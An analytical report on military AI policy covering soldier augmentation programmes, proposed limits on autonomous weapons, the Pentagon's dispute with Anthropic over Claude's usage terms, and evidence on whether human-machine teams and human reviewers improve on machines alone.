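The British and German planners write that augmentation is "not a shortcut", and that better sleep, nutrition and hydration could bring large gains at low cost and with little ethical risk. They rate brain interfaces and genetics as the most transformative technologies, but also among the least mature.

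### What reached the troops

| Technology | Furthest use so far |
|---|---|
| Night-vision goggles | Standard equipment in many infantry units |
| Laser eye surgery | Available to US troops in military hospitals since about 2000 |
| Stimulants | Caffeine gum in some rations; prescription drugs for some aircrew |
| TALOS components | Command says several are mature; no public figures on how many units use them |
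| Exoskeletons and harnesses | Short trials with soldiers |
| IVAS | Some version 1.2 prototypes used on the US–Mexico border; earlier versions in storage |
| Implanted brain interfaces | Patients in medical research |
| N3 devices | Laboratory research |

The first row changes how the IVAS test should be interpreted. The equipment that beat the headset at Fort Bragg included the Enhanced Night Vision Goggle-Binocular, which adds thermal images to ordinary night vision. Night vision counts as augmentation under the planners' wide definition, so the Army's test showed a simpler form of augmentation outperforming a more complex one.

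Counting this way makes augmentation look successful, but it also weakens the case for a large shift in research money. Most of the successes improve one ability, work for nearly everyone and can be removed at the end of a shift (laser surgery is the exception). The programmes that tried to improve several abilities at once, or to connect a healthy brain to a machine, have yet to deliver. The planners say they are mainly interested in new technology more closely integrated with the body, so the success of night vision does little to support their main argument.

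### Bad ideas or bad purchasing?

Supporters reply that IVAS failed because of how the Army designed and bought it, and that its failure is weak evidence against augmentation. They have good evidence. Malone (2026), in *Statement of Ms. Carmen Malone, Assistant Inspector General for Audit*, told a House subcommittee that the Army's fast-changing requirements had pushed the programme towards "immature technologies", which led to redesigns, delays and higher costs. GAO's auditors blame officials for moving into production with little evidence from realistic tests. The Army says it had finished buying the first 10,000 headsets before it decided not to issue them.

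The pattern extends beyond headsets. GAO lists IVAS among wasteful programmes, alongside a GPS satellite control system that the Space Force cancelled after spending more than $7 billion and a Navy frigate whose construction began before its design was complete. Few people would conclude from these failures that satellites or frigates are a bad idea. The drone boats that collided off California also had engineering problems, and the Pentagon responded by asking for more money for autonomy.

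The reply is less convincing for the other programmes. Battery weight was a problem for TALOS, and better contracts would not have reduced it. N3 was a research programme with demanding goals, and DARPA expects many such programmes to fail. Even with IVAS, it is hard to separate bad engineering from human limits. The Congressional Research Service points out that some users of commercial headsets get the same headaches and nausea, so part of the problem may come from wearing any such display for hours.

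Graham Markiewicz, a former infantry officer, thinks the Army chose the wrong job for the headset. In *IVAS* (Markiewicz, 2026), he calls it a "$22 billion solution in search of a problem" and argues that it would be most useful for counting equipment, training mechanics and guiding repairs. A mechanic in a hangar has light and time, and can put the headset down when it hurts. Rivet's chief executive told Military Times that the company is already adapting its glasses for aircraft and vehicle maintenance. Repair work would also be easy to measure by hours per job and number of mistakes.

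The next good evidence on augmentation in combat should come from Soldier Borne Mission Command. GAO says the programme plans continuous assessments with soldiers from Army brigades, and Defense Daily reports that the House Armed Services Committee wants a closer look at it to avoid a repeat of IVAS. The programme has much the same aim as IVAS, with different companies and, if the plans hold, better testing. If soldiers hit more targets with the new systems than with their current goggles, the problem with IVAS was probably mostly in how it was purchased. That will be much harder to argue if soldiers again shoot worse and feel sick.

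## The case for limiting what the money may be spent on

People who want rules first worry that the rules will otherwise come too late. By the time a ministry has bought a weapon that picks its own targets, it has trained crews and written war plans around it, and a contractor is waiting for the next order, so a new rule would take something away from all of them. A limit on research money applies earlier, when the weapon is still a proposal and can be refused with little disruption.

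### A ban in a funding law

The European Union has the clearest rule of this kind. Article 10(6) of the 2021 regulation on the European Defence Fund bars the fund from supporting lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over selecting and engaging targets in strikes against humans. It also bars work on anything that international law prohibits. The fund can still support early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures, such as ways to detect or shoot down another country's autonomous weapons.

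The wording narrows the ban a good deal. A weapon that destroys radars or other drones falls outside it, because it does not strike humans. Tanks are harder to classify, because they have people inside and the regulation does not define a strike against humans. The word "possibility" may matter most, because the developers of a drone that can wait for approval could argue that it qualifies, whatever setting troops later choose.

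Companies that apply for money first assess the ethical issues in their own projects. The European Commission and independent experts then screen the proposals before the Commission signs any grant, and look more closely at those that raise serious or complex issues. The Commission can reject a project on ethical grounds, or check it again after work starts.

There is no public record of the Commission refusing a project under Article 10(6). The rule may be deterring companies from proposing forbidden work, or the ban may be so narrow that it covers nothing they want to build. The Commission doesn't publish its reasons for rejecting projects, so outsiders can't tell which.

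The ban also applies only to the fund's own money, so national governments can still finance a weapon that the fund cannot. In 2021, France's defence ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted weapons with some autonomous functions, provided commanders set limits on them. The fund's budget period ends in 2027, so the EU will soon have to decide whether to keep the clause in any successor.

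### What the Red Cross would prohibit

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty that goes further than the European rule. In 2021 it recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and any whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict. It would allow others with limits on their targets, how long and how widely they operate, and their use near civilians. People would have to be able to supervise these weapons and switch them off in time.

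A sentry gun that fires at intruders unless a guard stops it might pass the European test, because the guard could step in. The ICRC would still ban it, because the gun itself selects a person and fires.

The ICRC argues partly from dignity. When software matches the heat and movement of a body to a stored pattern and fires, nobody has considered whether that particular person should die. A gunner shelling a distant trench doesn't consider each person in it either, but the ICRC's supporters can answer that the gunner at least chose that trench at that moment, whereas someone who launches an autonomous weapon may not know whom it will attack, or when. The argument is stronger against weapons that search for hours than against those that strike within seconds of launch.

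The legal argument rests on two rules in the laws of war. One protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and the other forbids attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. Both rules depend on circumstances that can change after a weapon is launched. For example, a drone might correctly recognise a rifle but miss that the soldier holding it is trying to surrender.

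In a 2018 paper that the Congressional Research Service summarises, however, the US government argued that automated targeting could strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. If so, a ban could lead to more deaths. Whether the argument holds depends on the weapon and where it is used, because finding radars in a desert is much easier than finding fighters in a town. This favours the ICRC's approach of banning some uses and restricting others over banning all autonomous weapons.

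Campaigners also fear that these weapons will spread. A nuclear bomb needs rare material and large factories, but someone who steals targeting software can copy it onto thousands of cheap drones. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to kill, and so easier for governments to go to war (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

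### If rivals do not comply

Opponents of limits reply that Russia and China would ignore them. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials have said the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

Past treaties support both sides. In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely, and the United States, Russia and China all joined. But armies had little need for those lasers. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines is closer to the present case because many generals valued mines. The same three powers stayed out, yet the use and trade of mines fell sharply for years. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared an attack by Russia, which was not bound by the treaty.

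The objection is strongest against a limit that one country adopts alone, and against limits on weapons that would be decisive in battle. It is much weaker against a ban on unpredictable weapons, which a sensible commander wouldn't want. Most proposals would still allow missile defence, where the argument from speed is strongest.

### What the American directive requires

The United States regulates how the Pentagon approves each autonomous weapon but bans no type outright. The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012 and was last revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government has called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level differs between, for example, a ship's gun facing incoming missiles and a drone searching a road. Critics consider this flexibility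 a weakness because a standard that changes with each weapon is hard to violate.

The senior review has more substance. Suppose a company offers a drone that circles over an area and attacks any rocket launcher it finds. Three officials must approve it before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary for research and engineering. Before troops receive it, it needs approval again from the first two and from the under secretary for acquisition. Testers have to show that the drone works against an enemy who is trying to fool it, and that it stays within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must break off or ask an operator what to do. If the way it operates changes, including through machine learning, it must be tested again.

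The directive does not apply to cyber weapons or unarmed systems, and it exempts some supervised defensive weapons from the senior review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for "urgent military need", though Congress now requires the Pentagon to report each waiver. Congress has also ordered annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

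Compliance is another difficulty. In October GAO published a survey of officials from 10 of the more than 300 AI projects under way at the Pentagon. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the 10 said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that helps teach those principles had permission to hire 10 people but had filled only three posts by February. The survey doesn't show that anyone broke Directive 3000.09, because the principles come from a separate 2021 memo and several of the projects were at an early stage, but it does suggest that rules are harder to apply than to write.

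### The revision that is overdue

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Three months later the military approved a new version of its targeting doctrine without announcing it. Its chapter on the future describes AI starting actions while people monitor, and includes a warning that American forces may have to adopt "completely autonomous systems" because of the speed of war and rivals' progress.

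The same document is cautious in places, according to NDTV. It warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use, and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", though it doesn't provide them.

That left the job to Directive 3000.09. Senator Joni Ernst raised the directive with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, at a hearing on 19 May, The Cipher Brief reported, and Michael said that month that it needed updating. When the Pentagon issued the 2023 version, officials already expected to revise its policies as AI matured, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). But Michael is also the under secretary for research and engineering, one of the three officials who must approve a new autonomous weapon before development, so he would be helping to loosen or tighten a check that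 he applies himself.

On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite the directive. *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, notes that his instructions were to adopt AI faster while preserving the chain of command. Those aims can conflict, and how the Pentagon balanced them would be the most important thing to look for in the new text.

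The deadline passed on 3 September. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive, so the 2023 version is still the latest public one. The defence secretary must report and explain any change to the congressional defence committees within 30 days, so some members of Congress may learn the new rules before the public does.

Michael Horowitz, who helped write the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he is not very worried about the revision. He expects the military to insist on reliable weapons, and he designed the current text to adapt to new technology. He would still like Congress to make people's central role in decisions about force a legal requirement. A directive is a weak guarantee for anyone who distrusts the department, because the department can rewrite it.

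### What Congress might add

The Senate Armed Services Committee took up that idea in June, in its version of the yearly defence policy bill. The bill would require that operators be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene, and take manual control if something failed. The weapon would also have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, which would help investigators after a mistake.

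The committee would turn the existing review into law and set up a database of failures and near misses. It would forbid using AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not using it to choose nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning the use of AI to choose nuclear targets in a separate bill.

These requirements would not ban autonomous weapons. Liang points out that the committee largely endorses such weapons and wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology. The bill requires a way to stop each weapon, but NOTUS observes that it does not spell out what human judgment would look like. An operator with two seconds and a blurred picture might therefore meet the requirement for human judgment.

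Testing is the weakest part of the plan. The committee would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that these weapons work in realistic conditions, but the administration's 2027 request would cut that office's budget by two-thirds. Unless Congress restores the money, the office would have to take on this extra work with a much smaller staff.

The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but it is less detailed and leaves more to the department. It is broader in one respect, because it would extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called that a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Software that lists buildings to bomb can affect who dies as much as a drone does, even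 though it is not a weapon.

Congress could also copy the European method and withhold money. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee would bar the Pentagon from spending money on AI for domestic surveillance that requires a warrant. A similar clause on weapons would be simple to write if legislators could agree on what it covered. Representative Barrett of Michigan proposed a looser restriction in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Barrett, 2026), which would forbid the use of AI in autonomous weapons for offensive lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The amendment reuses the phrase that critics already find too vague.

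The policy bill had not passed by 17 November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described its future as uncertain. If it fails this year, Congress may consider the Senate rules again. The committee based those rules largely on a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Reed is in line to chair the committee from January.

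### A supplier sets its own limits

Companies can also restrict how the Pentagon uses their products. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, lets military customers use it to develop weapons, analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The company prohibits two uses, lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused.

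Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that AI is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon argues that a private company shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military can carry out, and that commanders need to know their software will work. Defence officials began to doubt that they could count on Claude after Anthropic raised concerns about its use in an overseas operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

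In March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. The department ordered Claude removed from military systems and barred contractors from using Anthropic's products in defence work. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, under different laws, and got opposite results.

In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington decided for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The law in the California case concerns an "adversary", which suggests hostile intent, whereas the law in the Washington case covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work as needed. The majority held that Anthropic does this openly when it trains Claude to refuse some tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply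 Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges accepted that the company's intentions were noble but thought them irrelevant.

The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic disagreed with the decision and said it was considering further review.

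Both sides have a point about reliability. Amodei worries that the model will make mistakes, and the Pentagon worries that it will refuse an order. But a supplier's terms are a fragile way to impose limits, since they cover only that supplier's products and the customer can go elsewhere. The ruling may also make other companies reluctant to build in similar refusals.

A law would avoid much of this conflict. The Pentagon asks suppliers to permit every lawful use, so if Congress outlawed a particular use, that request would not cover it.

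### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 members that already bans blinding lasers. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted negotiations on a new agreement to start by the end of 2026. Before the treaty's review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting those negotiations.

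The conference instead ended before dawn on 21 November with an agreement to develop rules over the next two years. Governments settled on "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", the conference president, Julien Thoni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

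Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can veto a decision. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but conceded that people might see the glass as half empty. Campaigners took that view, and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes one who accused governments of "pushing the can down the road".

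Governments have yet to decide whether the rules will be legally binding, and which weapons to prohibit or only regulate. Even a binding ban might not limit research spending. The protocol on blinding lasers, for example, bans their use and transfer but not their development.

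## Whether people and machines together outperform machines alone

The case for funding human-machine teams first depends on a person and a machine doing better together than either would alone. Civilian researchers have tested this many times, and on average the team does worse than its better member would alone. Armed forces have also run many trials, but have published almost none that compare the team with each member working alone.

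### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI alone, and people with the AI's help did a task. The paper compared the combination with whichever of the two did better alone. This standard is demanding but sensible for a buyer, who could otherwise just use the better of the two.

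The experiments scored performance in different units, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a measure called Hedges' g. It is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual scores spread. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a gap of 5 points.

On average, combinations of people and AI scored 0.23 below the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 below) and 0.64 above people alone. So the AI usually improved people's performance, but it would often have done better alone.

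Which of the two results matters more depends on what a ministry is allowed to do. If the law requires a person to approve every attack, the ministry cannot use the machine alone, so the useful comparison is between a team and an unaided person. Teams usually do better than unaided people, but supporters of teaming expect them to outperform machines alone as well.

The average also hides a large split. Where people were better than the AI at the task, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One group of researchers found both results using the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI:

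| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. People who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one, for example, have little basis for overruling software that can tell them apart.

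The effect also depended on the kind of task. When people had to choose among fixed options, the combination did worse by 0.27. When they had to create something, such as text or an image, it did better by 0.19. The 34 results for creative tasks were too few to rule out a true effect of zero, but the difference between deciding and creating was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work divides more naturally, because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine filling-in to the machine. In most of the decision experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then chose the final answer.

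This weakens the case for military teaming, because many of the disputed uses are decisions between fixed options, such as whether a vehicle is a tank or which aircraft should attack it. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference in these experiments either, although teaming funds are partly meant to pay for better displays.

### How a weaker judge lowers accuracy

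Suppose software classifies 100 images by whether they show a tank and gets 90 right. An operator who would get 70 right alone reviews its answers and can reverse them. The operator corrects 6 of the software's 10 mistakes but also reverses 12 of its 90 correct answers. The final score is 90 + 6 − 12 = 84, which is better than the operator alone but worse than the software alone.

Suppose the same operator has poorer software that gets 60 right. If the operator still catches 60% of the mistakes and reverses about 13% of the correct answers, the result is 24 corrections and 8 new errors. The combined score is 60 + 24 − 8 = 76, higher than either could manage alone.

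In general, if software is right with probability *p*, and a reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *s* of its correct answers, the team's accuracy is

*p* + *c*(1 − *p*) − *sp*.

The reviewer helps only if *c*/*s* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). If the software is right 60% of the time, the reviewer has to catch errors at 1.5 times the rate of spoiling correct answers. At 90% the required ratio is 9, and at 99% it is 99. The operator in the example has a ratio of 4.5, so even if the operator's performance stays the same, their review makes the results worse once the software is right more than about 82% of the time.

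A reviewer can raise that ratio by knowing something the software doesn't. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) bases its theory on how much the partners' errors overlap and how well people can tell when their own answers are right. If the same camouflage fools both the operator and the software, a review adds nothing. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes earlier work that advises designers to identify a concrete source of improvement, such as access to different information, before assuming that a team will do better. A good example from the centaur argument is the gun operator who knows that a friendly helicopter is about to land.

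Combining human and AI answers can offer a large potential gain even when no tested method achieves it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a 2026 study, tested rules for deciding, item by item, whether to use a person's answer or an AI's. On one set of 717 items, Anthropic's Sonnet model got 53.4% right and unassisted people got 46.1%. The best rule only matched Sonnet. Choosing the right answer whenever either the person or the model had it would have scored 70.4%, so people were often right where the model was wrong, but the rules didn't identify those items.

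### Experiments with newer models

Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis used older kinds of AI, so one could reasonably object that people might work better with models they can talk to. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis in October only for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. The new analysis covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set.

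People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. Without eight outlying experiments, the loss shrinks to 0.20 but remains statistically significant. The 0.35 loss is larger than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence that teams are getting worse.

Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone. The others can show whether AI helps people, but not whether people and AI together outperform AI alone. The 54 may also differ from the others in ways that affect the answer.

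Two findings here offer some encouragement to supporters of teaming. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which only three experiments in the earlier analysis had tried. Explanations from the AI were now associated with larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as leads for future experiments, because the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

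Some human-machine teams outperform both the person and the machine working alone. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tested people and a language model on deciding how much stock to order, with a conventional formula's recommendation as a starting point. People who also saw the model's proposal scored 0.534 on average, compared with 0.484 for the better of the two working separately, a gain of about 10%. The experiment used only three stock-ordering problems, but participants' luck is very unlikely to explain the result.

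The 2026 analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so most of the models it covers are weaker than those a ministry could buy today. If newer models outperform people at a task by a wider margin, then by the same arithmetic as in the tank example, a human reviewer is even less likely to improve the results.

### The missing comparison in military trials

To test whether human-machine teams outperform machines alone in military use, researchers would run the same mission with people alone, machines alone and a team of both, then publish all the scores. The best-known trials fall short of this in different ways.

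| Trial | People alone | Machine alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated dogfights, 2020 | Score published | Score published | Not tested |
| Dogfights in real F-16s, 2023 | Result withheld | Result withheld | Not tested |
| Swarm of 100 robots | No score | No score | Missions completed |
| Maven targeting cell | An older cell with older tools | No score | Exercise performance |
| Air Force planning software, 2025 | Score published | Score published | No published quality score |
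| Uncrewed escorts, 2025–26 | No score | No score | Flown, with no combat score |

### Dogfights

In August 2020 DARPA staged a contest between AI programs flying simulated F-16s at close range. Heron Systems, a small company, built the winner, Falco, and trained it in billions of simulated dogfights. Falco then won 5–0 against an Air Force pilot, call sign "Banger", who had graduated from the weapons school's instructor course and flown the F-16 for more than 2,000 hours. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) reports that the program that finished second in the contest also beat a graduate of that course 5–0, so the result did not depend on Falco's design alone.

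Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI’s Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* lists the main reasons the simulation favoured the software. Falco received perfect information about both aircraft, while Banger had to look around through a virtual-reality headset. Falco also broke a training rule that keeps aircraft 500 feet apart, and Banger said that habits formed under such rules had held him back. But Banger, unlike Falco, could learn from one fight to the next. In the last fight he drew Falco down towards the minimum altitude, where earlier versions of the software had often crashed, but Falco still won.

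DARPA presented the contest as a step towards teaming. Programme manager Dan Javorsek hoped that software would handle the dogfighting while a pilot supervised several aircraft (DARPA, *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis*, 2020). The contest did not test that arrangement. It compared a machine with a person, so it gives no reason to think that Falco would have flown better with Banger's help.

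AI then flew a real aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A, which made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and fought a crewed F-16 in mock combat. When asked who had won, DARPA's programme manager told reporters that the purpose was to show that such tests could be safe (Defense One, 2024). That was a reasonable aim for a first trial, but the public has no score from real aircraft.

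The software has since worked without its most artificial advantage, simulated target data. In April 2026 the X-62A used an infrared sensor instead to intercept a T-38 jet 27 times over eight flights. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) calls the intercepts successful but gives no figures for a human pilot attempting the same ones. By September, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, AI was routinely flying mock dogfights at close range.

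Fighting beyond visual range is harder, because a pilot must work out what distant aircraft are doing from incomplete data. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* reported that in 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing let an AI agent manoeuvre a Gripen E fighter against a crewed Gripen in this kind of fight, and that the agent told the pilot when to fire. The agent and the pilot divided the work, but three flights can show only that this arrangement is workable. James Valpiani, who ran DARPA's follow-on programme until July 2026, said that hard questions remained about how well combat AI would perform in such fights and how far pilots could trust it.

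His programme now has a good tool for answering them. DARPA (2026) describes standard F-16s with a switch that passes control between the pilot and an AI agent. The Air Force could use these aircraft to fly the same scenario with the pilot in control, with the AI in control, and with the two sharing the work.

### One commander, 100 robots

According to IEEE Spectrum, earlier research found that each extra ground robot added to its operator's workload, which often reduced performance. DARPA's OFFSET programme used many more robots. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams and colleagues (2023) studied a commander directing 100 robots of different kinds on realistic missions. They estimated the commander's total workload from five components. The estimates frequently exceeded the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions.

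Adams and colleagues asked whether one person can supervise such a swarm and conclude that one can, but their finding doesn't establish how much the supervision contributed. If an overloaded commander still finishes the mission, the commander may have coped through skill, or the robots may have needed little help. To find out, DARPA would have had to run the same missions with a second commander, and again with nobody intervening after launch.

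The result helps the argument from numbers, because it suggests that a force can have more than a handful of robots per operator. But finishing a mission is a lenient measure, and we can't tell from it whether the commander would have noticed one of the hundred robots heading for the wrong building.

### Twenty people and two thousand

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people and the Maven Smart System to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Iraq cell, which many people regard as the most efficient in American history, had more than 2,000 staff. The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven and combines image recognition with software that passes a proposed target through each stage of approval.

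Probasco's research team interviewed people involved in the project and watched one exercise in June 2023. They studied how the Army developed the system and did not set out to measure its effect. The comparison is between a wartime headquarters and exercises held some 20 years later, with better satellites and networks and no enemy fire. Some of the 2,000 people may also have done work that the later 20 left to others. The public account gives no error rate for either group.

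The corps also didn't compare Maven's users with Maven alone. Both cells consisted of people with tools, so the figures show how better tools can help people, but not whether the 20 improved on the software's suggestions. A general from the same corps was less impressed in 2024. He gave the system a "C" and warned that AI could lead its users to the wrong conclusion, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists.

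Army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to attack or dismiss. If 20 people shared the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That's enough time to look at an image, but it leaves little time to find information the software doesn't have.

### Planning software

The Air Force's DASH experiments come closest to a proper test. At the September 2025 event, people took about 19 minutes to produce plans of action, and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best program's plans met that standard, the Air Force reported in January 2026. Comparing the best program with typical people favors the machine, but the gap is very wide.

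By the earlier formula, a reviewer of software that is right 97% of the time needs a ratio of about 32 to avoid doing harm. An officer who rejected one good plan in 20 would reject more good plans than there were bad ones to catch. But the score measures only whether a plan is valid. A valid plan can still risk too many aircraft for an unimportant target, and a commander who chooses well among ten valid plans adds something the score doesn't measure. One participant described some of the software's plans as about 80% of a solution and a good starting point, which suggests that people still had useful work to do.

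An event two months earlier had compared people matching weapons to targets with and without software. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that the machines made recommendations 16 times as fast as people, with similar error rates. Because their accuracy was similar, the event was a good chance to test whether a team of people and machines could outperform either alone. The Air Force measured the quality of the team's work but has not published the score.

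The 2026 events have so far produced more evidence about speed. One battle manager, a captain, said that with the new tools his team completed five or six tasks in 50 minutes to an hour, the time one task had taken before, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. That would be a large gain in output if the quality held up, but it is one person's account, and the data analysis was still under way.

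### Uncrewed escorts

The evidence is thinnest on whether uncrewed escorts help win fights. In 2025, F-15E and F-16C crews controlled four XQ-58 drones, as FlightGlobal's *F-15E and F-16C fighters control four XQ-58s in US Air Force tests* reported. The F-22 pilot in the October 2026 flight directed only one YFQ-44A, and the Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres or simulated combat tasks it performed, according to Airforce Technology. Both trials show that a pilot can direct an escort from a cockpit.

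An exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada in July 2026 was closer to real operations. Crews refuelled YFQ-44As, loaded them with inert missiles and relaunched them, and the aircraft flew alongside crewed ones in simulated scenarios. Staff from the Air Force's operational test centre collected data, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). The exercise measured, for example, how much equipment and how many people the aircraft need away from a main base. It included no comparable missions by crewed fighters alone or by escorts without a pilot directing them.

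The Air Force plans to buy escorts without waiting for those comparisons. It wants 500 combat-ready by 2032, out of a planned fleet of 1,000, and has requested $996.5 million for purchases in 2027. Even a perfect trial might show that much of the escorts' value comes from having more missiles in the air and fewer pilots at risk. Those are good reasons to buy them, but they would also apply to aircraft that fought without a pilot's direction.

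### Which tasks suit teams

The evidence for teams is strongest where people are still better than the software at the task, as with the bird photographs, or where each partner does a different part of the work. For armed forces, that favours having software calculate routes or fly the aircraft while a person sets the goal and weighs the risks. Drafting orders and other open-ended work may also suit teams, though the gain in creative tasks is less certain. The evidence in all these cases comes mainly from civilian experiments.

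Machines alone look stronger where the task is narrow, the data are good and the software is already well ahead of people, as in simulated close-range dogfighting or producing plans that satisfy a list of stated constraints. Supporters of autonomy can't assume the same holds for identifying targets on a cluttered battlefield, because no public military trial has tested people, software and human-machine teams on that task under the same conditions.

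People who improve a machine's results can begin to worsen them as the machine gets better, as happened in chess. An operator who improves a targeting program's accuracy this year may lower it after the next update, and the Pentagon would notice only if it also tested the program without the operator.

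## Whether a human in the loop catches the machine's errors

Armed forces publish almost nothing about how many machine errors their human reviewers catch. The evidence comes from laboratory experiments, including one with future army officers, and from attacks that someone could have stopped but did not. People catch some errors, but a rule requiring their approval does little by itself to ensure that they catch them.

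### How approval fails

Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, as when an operator approves an attack on a bus because the software labelled it a troop carrier. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine gave no warning.

An operator with only a few seconds can read the software's label but can do little to check it. More time helps little without independent information. If a database wrongly lists a clinic as a barracks, software that uses the database will label the clinic a barracks, and an operator who checks the label against the same database won't catch the error.

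Errors are also harder to catch when software rarely makes them, because people are bad at finding things that are rarely there. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task much like screening luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Someone checking software that is right 99% of the time is looking for errors that are just as rare. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

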